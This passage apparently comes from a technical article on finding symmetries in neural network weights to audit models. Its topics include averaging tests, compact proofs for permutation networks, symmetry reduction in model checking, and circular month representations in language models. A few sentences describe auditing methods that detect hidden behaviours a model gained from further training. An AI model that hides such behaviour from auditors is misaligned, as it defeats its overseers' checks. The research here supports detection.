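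The first layer's weights act on the encoded values, so the auditor needs ρ(g) to test the weights. Chiba and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an exact test can reveal a symmetry only if the shape has it and the encoding can express it as a matrix. If a network with the horizontal-and-vertical encoding learns an equilateral triangle, the exact test can't reveal the triangle's 120-degree rotations, however well the network has learned them.

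An encoding with three axes, 120 degrees apart, can express turns by multiples of 60 degrees but not quarter turns. A third encoding, with sines and cosines along random directions, can express only a half turn. The experimental results largely matched these limits. The horizontal-and-vertical encoding let the researchers detect the symmetries of a square but suppressed the rotations of a triangle. The three-axis encoding made the symmetries of triangles and hexagons easier to detect, and the random one mainly revealed half turns. When an encoding couldn't express a transformation exactly, Chiba and colleagues used the nearest distance-preserving matrix.

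The result also depends on what the auditor computes from the weights. Chiba and colleagues mainly used W₀ᵀW₀, where W₀ is the matrix of weights into the first layer. Each entry of W₀ᵀW₀ corresponds to a pair of encoded inputs and is the sum, over all neurons, of the product of their weights into that neuron. Reordering the neurons doesn't change these sums, so the auditor doesn't need to match neurons first. The test compares W₀ᵀW₀ before and after a transformation, and needs no data.

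Such a summary can miss an exception in a later layer. Suppose a network with two inputs computes

ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + 5 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂).

The incoming weights are symmetric under swapping the inputs, and W₀ᵀW₀ has 5 in both diagonal entries and 4 in both off-diagonal entries. But the output is 7 for the input (1, 0) and 11 for (0, 1), because one neuron has five times the outgoing weight of the other. Chiba and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring a summary that is unchanged only when the network's function is unchanged. An auditor would have to check that requirement or examine all the layers.

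### What each method needs

| Method | What the auditor supplies | Data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging test | The group, the family members and their order | No | One pass through the weights |
| Flipping and matching (Bökman and Kahl) | The group | Yes | Running two networks and comparing all pairs of channels in each layer |
| Ordering by connections | The family members | No | Comparing all pairs of neurons in the family |
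| LieGG (Moskalev and colleagues) | Nothing if there are few inputs; the kind of transformation for images | Yes | A gradient for each example, and up to n² unknowns for n inputs |
| First-layer summary (Chiba and colleagues) | A list of transformations and the encoding | No | One comparison for each transformation |

Only LieGG and ordering by connections can work without a guess at the group. A related method, which splits the weights of small networks into waves, requires knowing the group but can reveal much more about the computation. Matching becomes slow in wide layers, since a layer with 10,000 channels has 100 million pairs to compare. Once an auditor has a group and an ordering, the averaging test takes almost no computation, and it is the only method here that directly identifies the weight that doesn't fit.

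### Whether neurons are the right units

The averaging test as described and neuron matching both assume that each member of a family is a single neuron. If a layer stores four curve features as different mixtures of three neurons, rotating the image doesn't move the activation from one neuron to another, so no reordering of the neurons will match the change. The averaging formula still works if ρ_in(g) and ρ_out(g) are matrices that describe how the mixtures change, but the auditor must estimate them. The matrix M that Erdogan and Lucic trained with their autoencoder is one such estimate.

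For several years, most researchers considered single neurons the wrong units of analysis. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not natural units for human understanding. That year, an automated study at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

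Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project, now blames the design of the old networks and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. The best-known example of superposition was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination, so the network wasn't storing the car feature there. Many other neurons that seemed to mix meanings had started with one meaning and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string.

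The estimate that 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages as a borderline case and doubts that the distinction matters much in interpretability. It does matter to an auditor looking for families, because two neurons for the same idiom in different languages may belong to a family, while one neuron for both is invariant to language.

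Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion about language models by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the evangelist John, though the inputs seem unrelated. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network. That would help an auditor compare supposed copies in different layers.

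In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well short descriptions capture the behavior of neurons in another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Qwen also has groups of neurons called experts, only some of which process each token. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

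In reply, inneratom-ai objected that this sparsity figure came from a single model and left out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which assigns tokens to experts. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. These results weaken the case for sparsity, but inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of neurons have one main function.

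The connections between neurons may be noisy even if the neurons themselves are clean. In a language model, neurons in different layers have no direct weights between them. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output weights, and adds the result to a shared running total called the residual stream, which later neurons read through their input weights. To estimate the direct connection between two neurons, an auditor can multiply the earlier neuron's output weights by the later neuron's input weights, entry by entry, and add up the products. Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*). If that is right, accidental overlaps in the residual stream would add many small mismatches to the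 residual of an averaging test, and an auditor would have to distinguish a weak exception from this noise.

Clean neurons also may not come in families. When Cammarata trained smaller versions of the image network, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. So a family might exist only above a certain model size, and an auditor can't assume that a family found in a large model also exists in a smaller version.

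An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can also compare each neuron with its counterpart in that version, rather than with its copies. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this for models that had gained hidden behaviours from further training, and used the changes to build auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. This requires no symmetry, but it can reveal only what changed between the two versions. If the earlier version already had the behaviour, the auditor would still need another standard, such as a family of matching neurons, to recognise it as unusual.

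## Small networks: where the saving has been measured

Matching weights should make a network quicker to check. The methods described so far don't measure how much quicker, but researchers have measured this for networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine permutations. A computer can run such a network on every possible input in about two seconds, so the researchers could compare what they proved about a network with its actual behavior.

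### Two explanations of the same networks

A permutation of five objects moves the object in each of five places to a new place or leaves it where it is. There are 120 of these permutations, and they form a group called S5. The network receives two of them, x and y, and has to name xy, the permutation with the same effect as y followed by x. That makes 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible questions. The network gives each possible answer z a score,

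f(z | x, y) = c(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)],

and chooses the answer with the highest score. Here lᵢ(x) and rᵢ(y) are the weights from the two inputs into neuron i, uᵢ(z) is the neuron's weight to answer z, and c(z) is a constant. A network with 128 neurons has 128 × 360 = 46,080 of these weights, once the input layers are multiplied out.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that the networks multiply matrices. A representation ρ of a group assigns each member a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their combination: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). One representation of S5 assigns each permutation the 5-by-5 matrix that rearranges five coordinates in the same way. Rearranging the coordinates doesn't change their sum, so restricting to coordinates that sum to zero gives a four-dimensional representation, called the standard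 representation. The sign representation assigns each permutation a single number, +1 if it consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if it consists of an odd number.

On this account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and gives each answer z the score tr ρ(xyz⁻¹), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the standard representation, this score is one less than the number of objects that xy and z move to the same place. It reaches its maximum of 4 only when z = xy.

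Their evidence came from a group version of Fourier analysis. Ordinary Fourier analysis splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. The group version splits a list of numbers, one for each member of the group, into parts that belong to different irreducible representations (those that can't be broken into smaller representations). S5 has seven of these, and one of dimension d accounts for d² of the list's 120 dimensions.

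In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, almost all of the input weights lay in 17 of the 120 dimensions: 16 for the standard representation and one for the sign. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, 7 used only the sign, and 2 never fired. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that corresponded to ρ(xy) in the standard representation, the network did worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that corresponded to ρ(x) and ρ(y) alone did not hurt performance. These results showed which components the network used, but they didn't explain how a layer of ReLUs could multiply two matrices.

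Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task with the same architecture and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign. They argued that each neuron rules out a set of answers. Take a neuron that tests whether xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose y moves that object to place p, and x moves whatever is in place q to place 1. Then xy moves 5 to 1 exactly when p = q. In their example, the neuron computes

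ReLU[v(q) − v(p)],

where v is 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for places 1 to 5. If the neuron fires, p and q must differ, so the network can lower the score of every answer that moves 5 to 1. The ReLU hides the cases where the difference is negative, and other neurons have to cover those. There are 25 tests of this kind, one for each pair of places, and together they single out the right answer.

A subgroup divides S5, the group of permutations of five objects, into blocks of equal size called cosets. For example, one subgroup gives five cosets of 24, each made up of the permutations that move 5 to a particular place. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on permutations of six objects. They compared each neuron with every subgroup and found that over 99% of neurons fitted one by their measure. Most of these neurons had input weights that were almost exactly constant on each coset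 of that subgroup.

They also found that reversing the sign of one input's weights reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs of both inputs' weights left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a neuron respond to negative differences too, lowered the loss even further. They considered this last result natural under their own account but strange under the matrix account.

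However, these interventions can't confirm the coset account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated them on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53 and found the same effects. Those networks can't be using cosets in this way, because 53 is prime and the group's only subgroups are therefore itself and the one containing only zero.

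### One circuit behind both explanations

Wu and colleagues found that both explanations describe parts of one circuit. In this circuit, the matrices of the representation merely shuffle a small set of vectors, B. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from the set, b and b′, and all the neurons share another vector, a. Up to scaling, the neuron's weights are

l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a, r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′, u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′.

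A complete circuit covers every pair, so it computes

f(z | x, y) = −Σ_{b,b′} bᵀρ(z)b′ ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′].

For the standard representation, B has five vectors, one for each place, so the circuit needs 25 neurons. The vector a holds five values, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example above. The neuron that tests whether 5 moves to 1 is one of the 25.

A change of variables reveals the symmetry. Since ρ(x) only shuffles the vectors in B, a sum over every b can also be written as a sum over every ρ(x)c, with c in B. Substituting b = ρ(x)c and b′ = ρ(y)⁻¹c′, and using the fact that these matrices preserve lengths and angles, gives

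f(z | x, y) = −Σ_{c,c′} cᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′ ReLU[aᵀ(c − c′)].

The inputs no longer appear inside the ReLU. The score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Combining x or y with another permutation therefore only changes which answer gets which score. The architecture does not require this symmetry, which Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance, meaning equivariance in each of the two inputs.

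The five example values show what this means in practice. With g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the score works out as

8 − Σₖ ReLU[v(g(k)) − v(k)],

where k runs over the five places. For the right answer, g moves nothing, so the score is 8. The closest wrong answers swap two places with neighbouring values and score 6. The right answer therefore leads by 2 on all 14,400 questions, and anyone who has checked one question has checked them all.

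The 25 neurons are a feature family in the same sense as the curve detectors. Combining x with another permutation passes each neuron's activation to another neuron in the family. The earlier studies correctly described individual neurons but missed that the family contains every pair and that its members share the same a.

The circuit also explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 training runs learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, the standard multiplied by the sign. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit therefore takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. The choice of representations varied from run to run, so an auditor who understood one trained network would still have to find out which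 circuits the next one had learned.

### A proof that is shorter than trying every input

Real weights only approximate this circuit, so the algebra alone doesn't guarantee anything about a trained network. Wu and colleagues provided a guarantee using a compact proof, which takes less computation to check than running the model on every input. They wrote a program that takes the weights and a proposed interpretation and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the interpretation is wrong, though a bad interpretation can make it too low to be useful.

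The program works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the proposed circuit exactly.
2. Run the idealised network on one question to find its margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. By symmetry, the margin is the same for every question.
3. For each question, calculate the most by which the differences between the real and idealised weights could reduce that lead.
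4. Count the questions for which the margin is larger than this distance. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

Suppose a network matches the example circuit except that one neuron's weight to one answer is 0.2 too high. The neuron's activation never exceeds 8, so the error adds at most 1.6 to that answer's score. This is less than the margin of 2, so every answer is still guaranteed to be correct. If the weight is 0.4 too high, the error exceeds the margin whenever the activation is 6 or 8, which happens on 12% of questions. The test would then be unable to guarantee the answers to up to 12% of questions, though the network might still answer many of them correctly. An auditor could run the network on just those questions.

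The idealised network contains only the symmetric pattern, and the distance accounts for everything else, including any exception. The proof therefore doesn't assume that the copies match.

Running the network on one pair of inputs takes about m|G| steps, where m is the number of neurons and |G| the number of permutations. Trying all |G|² pairs therefore takes on the order of m|G|³ steps. The compact proof takes on the order of m|G|². It still goes through every pair, but it uses the total size of the activations and weight errors to bound the error in all 120 scores at once. For 128 neurons and 120 permutations, m|G|³ is about 221 million and m|G|² is about 1.8 million.

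### How much the proof saved

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and published two sets of results. The earlier set is in the first version of their paper, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024).

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to try every input | 2.01 s | 2.20 s |
| Average time to check the compact proof | 0.61 s | 0.75 s |
| Average guaranteed accuracy, all networks | 51.0% | 50.4% |
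| Networks known not to fit the circuit | 38% | 45% |
| Average guaranteed accuracy, remaining networks | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| Networks with a guarantee of at least 95% | 45% | 45% |
| Guaranteed accuracy using the coset account | 0% | 0% |

Using the symmetry made checking about three times as fast in both versions, far less than the 120-fold difference in step counts. The step counts leave out constant overhead, which matters in such a short computation. The advantage should grow with the size of the group.

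The times exclude finding the interpretation, which an automated search did by sorting the neurons' vectors into clusters. The clustering was fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran the search several times for each network and kept the interpretation that gave the best bound. They had also needed human insight to discover the circuit. The measured saving is therefore only in checking a symmetry that is already known. The method is unnecessary for a network that can be tested on every input in two seconds, but testing a large network that way is impossible.

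The guarantee also covers only accuracy. When Wu and colleagues adapted the method to bound the loss, which also depends on how confident the network is, they didn't get a meaningful result.

The coset account failed because it leaves too much unspecified. It requires a neuron's inputs to cancel when xy is in a particular coset, but it doesn't set how far from zero their sum should be otherwise, or exactly what the output weights should be. The program had to use the worst case for both, and the resulting distance was larger than the margin. This doesn't prove the account false, and Wu and colleagues accept that it contains real observations and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

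### What the failed proofs revealed

Most networks had a bound near either 100% or 0%, though almost all answered nearly every question correctly. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of the networks departed from the circuit in one of two ways.

In some networks, the vector a differed between neurons. The change of variables removes the inputs from the ReLU only if all the neurons share the same a. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had got stuck at a poor solution. In others, the family was missing some of its pairs. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, but don't fully understand how the networks work.

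The 2025 version identified more of these misfits than the first version, but the average guarantee across all the networks hardly changed. So the rise from 82.3% to 91.7% among the remaining networks seems to come mostly from recognising more of the failures as misfits rather than from a stronger proof.

All 100 networks passed the tests for individual neurons, with neurons that used a single representation and had nearly constant weights on cosets. But in almost half of the networks, the neurons didn't fit together as expected. An auditor who studied a few neurons closely and extended the conclusion to the rest would have missed this problem, which the attempt at a proof revealed.

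The circuit was also less common in other groups. Of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained on the 24 permutations of four objects, 48% didn't fit the circuit. For the 60 even permutations of five objects, 78% didn't fit, mostly because pairs were missing. Networks seem more likely to learn incomplete families when the group needs a larger set of vectors relative to its size. So a network may perform a perfectly symmetric task almost perfectly and still lack the complete family that the shortcut needs.

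### Structureless noise

Jason Gross, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier led work on compact proofs for tiny transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. He described it in a 2025 interview, Filan's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Trying every input takes about a minute when the transformer receives four numbers. Gross estimated that with twenty numbers it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

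A proof can avoid most of that work by using the fact that the transformer gets its answer by attending to a single number. If the proof treats everything else as error, its length is proportional to the cube of the number of possible input values, however many numbers the transformer receives. Without this fact, the length grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Shorter proofs have to deal with what Gross calls structureless noise. The transformer's attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. If researchers remove that pattern from the attention weights, what remains looks roughly random. It does nothing useful, but it isn't zero, so a proof has to show that it never adds up to something harmful.

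This is difficult because a proof has to cover the worst case. Suppose 100 unrelated errors each raise or lower a score by 0.01. They mostly cancel, so the total is typically about 0.1, and a network with a margin of 0.5 would almost always be right. A proof that uses only the size of each error can't guarantee this, because the total would be 1 if all the errors had the same sign.

The residual left after averaging a large network's weights over a symmetry would cause the same problem, because its entries could all be tiny and still produce a distance larger than the margin. A computer can check every entry of a single weight matrix, but the noise passes through several matrices and the nonlinear steps between them. Multiplying out the matrices is feasible, but considering every way the nonlinear steps could respond may take as much computation as trying every input.

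Gross suggested training networks further to suppress the noise, or sampling it to get a guarantee that holds with high probability. Sampling works well when the noise is spread evenly, but it is likely to miss a single exception. If one entry in a million is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including it.

Gross called current interpretability work "horrible" by the standard of full proofs, because it hardly improves on trying every input. He thought it was doing decently at discovering meaningful structure in networks.

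### Symmetry without a mathematical group

Most tasks aren't based on an exact group, and Filan questioned whether lessons from permutations would apply to language. Gross replied that the symmetry in these proofs has two ingredients that should also occur in language: the network ignores some differences between inputs, and it treats inputs that are otherwise alike in the same way. For example, a model might treat two synonyms, or two capitalisations of a word, almost identically. A proof could then merge the two cases and check them once.

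This is closer to the looser feature families in image models, such as dogs with long and short snouts, than to the rotations of a curve. In the permutation task, replacing x with another permutation always changes the right answer in a known way, but capitalising "polish" can change the word's meaning. Anyone writing the proof would have to find such cases and treat them separately, or include them in the proof's error.

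Gross hoped to use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once, to find what could be merged. The proof would check features instead of individual inputs, then bound how much each pair of features interacts. The work would grow with the square of the number of features. When he spoke to Filan, the project was about four weeks old, and he expected that a complete proof would almost certainly give an empty guarantee. His more modest aim was to use the size of the error terms to locate interactions that the features didn't explain.

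### Enforcing a symmetry to read the algorithm

If researchers can't find the symmetry of a task in a network's weights, they can train another network that has to respect it. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, did this for transformers that learn to classify from examples in their input. Each input contained one point to classify and 64 example points, each described by seven numbers and labelled with one of three classes. Reordering the seven numbers in the same way for every point shouldn't change the answer, and renaming the classes should rename the answer to match.

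An ordinary transformer learned the task about as well as standard statistical methods, but its weights had little visible structure. Lutz and colleagues then trained a second transformer in which each layer computes

Z + Attn(ZP)Pᵀ,

where Z is the table of activations, Attn is the attention step, and P is a random reordering of the seven numbers and, separately, of the three classes. A fixed P would achieve nothing, because the weights could adjust to it. Since P changes on every pass during training, the weights have to work in any order.

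Each layer has two combined 10-by-10 weight matrices, each with 100 entries. Exact symmetry under these reorderings would leave six independent values. Lutz and colleagues found that two values, one for the features and one for the labels, were enough to describe each matrix well.

With so few values, they could write down what a layer does. If X holds the points' features and Y their labels, each layer computes approximately

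A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ), X ← X + α′AX, Y ← Y + γ′AY,

where softmax turns the similarities into attention weights, and the labels are first centred so that they average zero across the classes. Each point moves in the direction of a weighted average of the examples most similar to it in features and labels. Over several layers the classes separate, and the unlabelled point drifts towards one of them and picks up its label.

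With this algorithm, extra unlabelled points should help because they show where the classes lie. This held for a transformer trained on inputs with eight labelled points, whose accuracy rose from about 75% to more than 80% as the researchers added up to 120 unlabelled ones.

Wu and colleagues looked for a symmetry in the weights of the network they wanted to explain and bounded how far the network departed from it. Lutz and colleagues, however, read the algorithm from a different network, in which the symmetry was enforced, and argued that the original behaves the same way. On the same inputs, the two kinds of network were about as similar as two ordinary transformers from different training runs. After the researchers averaged the predictions of five runs of each kind, their probabilities for the right class agreed with an R² above 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two-value version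 agreed less closely with the ordinary transformer, at about 0.9.

Lutz and colleagues conclude that the symmetric network is a faithful proxy for the ordinary one. That is reasonable for typical inputs, and their tests compared how the output responds to small changes in each point as well as the predictions themselves. But networks can behave similarly while using different mechanisms, as in the case of the network that recognised an animal by its left-pointing ear. A separately trained symmetric network would also lack any exceptions to the symmetry that the original contains. An auditor could use the symmetric network to form a hypothesis, but would still have to test it on the original's weights. Developers could avoid this problem by deploying the symmetric network itself, which was just as accurate on these tasks.

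### Symmetry reduction in software verification

Software engineers have used symmetry to shorten proofs since the 1990s. In model checking, a computer explores every state that a system can reach to check whether a property always holds. Suppose ten identical programs share a printer, and each is idle, waiting or printing. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If the programs are interchangeable, only the number of programs in each condition matters, which leaves 66 cases.

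This shortcut is sound under two conditions. First, if the system can move from state s to state t, it must also be able to move from g(s) to g(t) for every reordering g of the programs. Second, the property being checked must have the same truth value in s and g(s). "No two programs ever print at once" meets the second condition, but "program 5 never prints" does not. Some model checkers guarantee the first condition by using a programming language that lets a program test whether two identification numbers are equal but not which is larger. The checker can then rely on the symmetry without examining every state. This is impossible with weights that match only approximately.

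Real systems often break the symmetry slightly. Suppose the printer always goes to the waiting program with the lowest number. If programs 2 and 5 are both waiting, program 2 gets it. Exchanging the two leaves the state unchanged, but the exchanged move would give the printer to program 5, which isn't allowed, so the first condition fails.

A weaker condition is enough here. Whenever s can move to t, g(s) must be able to move to some reordered version of t, though not necessarily g(t). One of the waiting programs always gets the printer, so the 66 cases still correctly describe how many programs are idle, waiting or printing. The checker can use them to prove that no two programs print at once, but not that program 5 will eventually get its turn. Under this rule, it might wait forever.

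A serious exception breaks even the weaker condition. Suppose program 7 can start printing while another program is using the printer. A checker that treats all ten programs as interchangeable might examine only a state in which program 1 is waiting, and report that the system is safe. An engineer who knows about the exception can instead use a smaller group that reorders only the other nine programs. Those nine have 55 cases and program 7 has three conditions, so there are 165 cases to check. That is 99 more than before, but still far fewer than 59,049.

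## Language models: symmetry in representations

Text can be symmetric in its statistics, even though no operation turns one sentence into another the way rotation turns one photograph into another. If someone replaced every month in a large collection of text with the next one, so that January became February and December became January, the table of which months tend to appear near each other would hardly change. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows how this symmetry can cause a language model's representations of the months to form a circle.

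*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) had already reported these circles for days of the week and months of the year in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To see one, researchers plot a model's activations for the twelve months along their principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most.

### From word counts to a circle

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j within a few words of each other. Karkada and colleagues measure how strongly two words go together by

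Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

This is zero if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 2/3 if they do so twice as often.

A word-embedding model, one of the simplest kinds of language model, gives each word a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts the vectors so that multiplying the vectors for words i and j entry by entry and adding up the products gives roughly Mᵢⱼ. An eigenvector of M is a vector v for which Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Each dimension of the trained word vectors, taken across all the words, is one eigenvector of M scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. A model with few dimensions keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

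Suppose that M for two months depends only on the gap d between them, so that Mᵢⱼ = C(d). This is the weight condition from the curve-detector example, with T moving each month to the next, but applied to word statistics instead of weights. It reduces the 78 separate values in the twelve-month table to seven, one for each gap from zero to six months. Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, so the table is a circulant matrix.

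The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. Take vⱼ = cos(2πkj/12), which rises and falls k times a year. Entry i of Mv is

Σ_d C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/12) = [Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)] cos(2πki/12),

where d runs over the twelve possible shifts. The sine terms cancel because C is the same for a gap forwards and a gap backwards. The bracket doesn't depend on i, so it is the eigenvalue λₖ. A sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, so for k from 1 to 5 the waves come in pairs, and each pair gives month m the coordinates

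√(λₖ/6) × (cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12)).

For k = 1, this is a circle with a step of 30 degrees from each month to the next.

The four seasons are a smaller example. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Then λ₁ = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and λ₂ = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.2. The wave with k = 0 is the same for every season, so it disappears when researchers subtract the average. The strongest of the remaining waves rises and falls once a year, and it puts the seasons at the corners of a square. The faster wave adds a smaller coordinate that raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn. The second pair of waves bends the circle of months similarly, into the saddle shape of a Pringle.

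### The match with real text and a real model

Karkada and colleagues counted words in English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words and a vocabulary of 25,000. The table for the months was close to circulant, and M fell roughly exponentially as the gap between months grew. The predicted shapes resembled both the word vectors computed from these counts and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The comparison with Gemma rests mainly on plots. The proof covers only word-embedding models, while a language model also learns from word order and longer contexts.

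The same approach works for years and for American states. Years form an open curve because the last year doesn't lead back to the first. For states, M depends on distance on the map.

The geometry has some exceptions. "May" is also a verb, which pulls its word vector off the circle of months. Gemma's activation for "May" was also off the circle when the prompt was only that word, but moved towards it when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss. Because Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar. An auditor who found an item out of place would therefore have to rule out several harmless causes.

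### Removing the months' statistics

Other exceptions are not visible in the word vectors. Karkada and colleagues set the entry for every pair of months in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if months appeared near each other only by chance, and then computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding May, still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors were close to the deleted values.

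The paper describes this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but the experiment edited the table and did not retrain a language model on the reduced text.

The deleted information came back through other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. If each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is

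P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

then averaging over the year makes M for any two words depend only on the gap between their favourite times. Every seasonal word contributes to the same yearly wave, so the wave's eigenvalue grows with the number of such words. The edit to the months stays the same size, so with enough seasonal words it hardly moves the leading eigenvectors.

Karkada and colleagues checked this by building much smaller tables. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, even after they deleted the entries pairing one month with another. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

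When the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, the model keeps the table's broad pattern and uses it to fill in the deleted entries. Vectors with as many dimensions as words can instead reproduce the table entry by entry, gaps included.

A regular circle is therefore weak evidence that the data have no exceptions. Suppose the relationship between March and September in the training text were quite different from that of every other pair of months six months apart. This would affect two of the 625 million entries in the table, and the circle would look much the same. A language model could still learn the exception from the sentences themselves and act on it.

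Symmetric data can also produce no circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and rebuild it, on twelve features whose correlations followed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve they were all at right angles to each other, so their order was no longer visible. In a similar network trained on real text, the months lost their ordered arrangement at a smaller size than the Roman numerals did. An auditor who searches for circles could therefore miss a family because the model had plenty of room to store it.

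### Chords and stars

In October 2026, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory from cycles and grids to any finite group and to compact groups, which include continuous ones such as all rotations in three dimensions. They assume that a group acts on a family of words without changing the statistics:

M(gx, gy) = M(x, y) for every transformation g.

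If v is an eigenvector of M, transforming it by g gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue form a space that the group maps to itself. The smallest such spaces are the irreducible representations, which also appeared in the permutation networks. The symmetry therefore determines which shapes the word vectors can form, and the text determines the size of each. For the months, the shapes are the waves derived above.

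To test the assumption, Storan and colleagues averaged M over the group, as in the averaging test for weights, and calculated R², the share of the variation between entries that the averaged table explains. R² was 0.87 for the months in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The word "may" occurred about six times as often as the other months, so before the test they kept only the 16% of cases where a neighbouring number or month suggested that it meant the month.

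The second test used the chords in 371 Bach chorales. Major and minor triads are the basic three-note chords, and there are 24 of them. Transposition moves every note up by the same amount, and inversion turns a chord upside down, which swaps major and minor. Together these operations form a group of 24 transformations. For any two triads, exactly one of these transformations turns the first into the second.

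| Assumption about the chord table | Separate values | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1 |
| Transposition makes no difference | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion make no difference | 19 | 0.822 |

Adding inversion removes seven values, with a loss of less than one percentage point. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 0.822. The theory also predicted the leading two dimensions of the chord vectors almost exactly, with an average cosine of 0.98. In these dimensions, the chords follow the circle of fifths, which musicians use to organise keys. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, had a similar arrangement, with an average cosine of 0.91.

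The third family is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear formula fitted on other objects could estimate an object's position in the sky from the activations, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees.

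If the statistics depend only on the angle between two objects, Storan and colleagues' theory predicts that the coordinates will be spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sines and cosines are to a circle. The three harmonics of degree 1 give the sphere, and the five of degree 2 vary faster across the sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found the harmonics in roughly the predicted order in five of the seven models.

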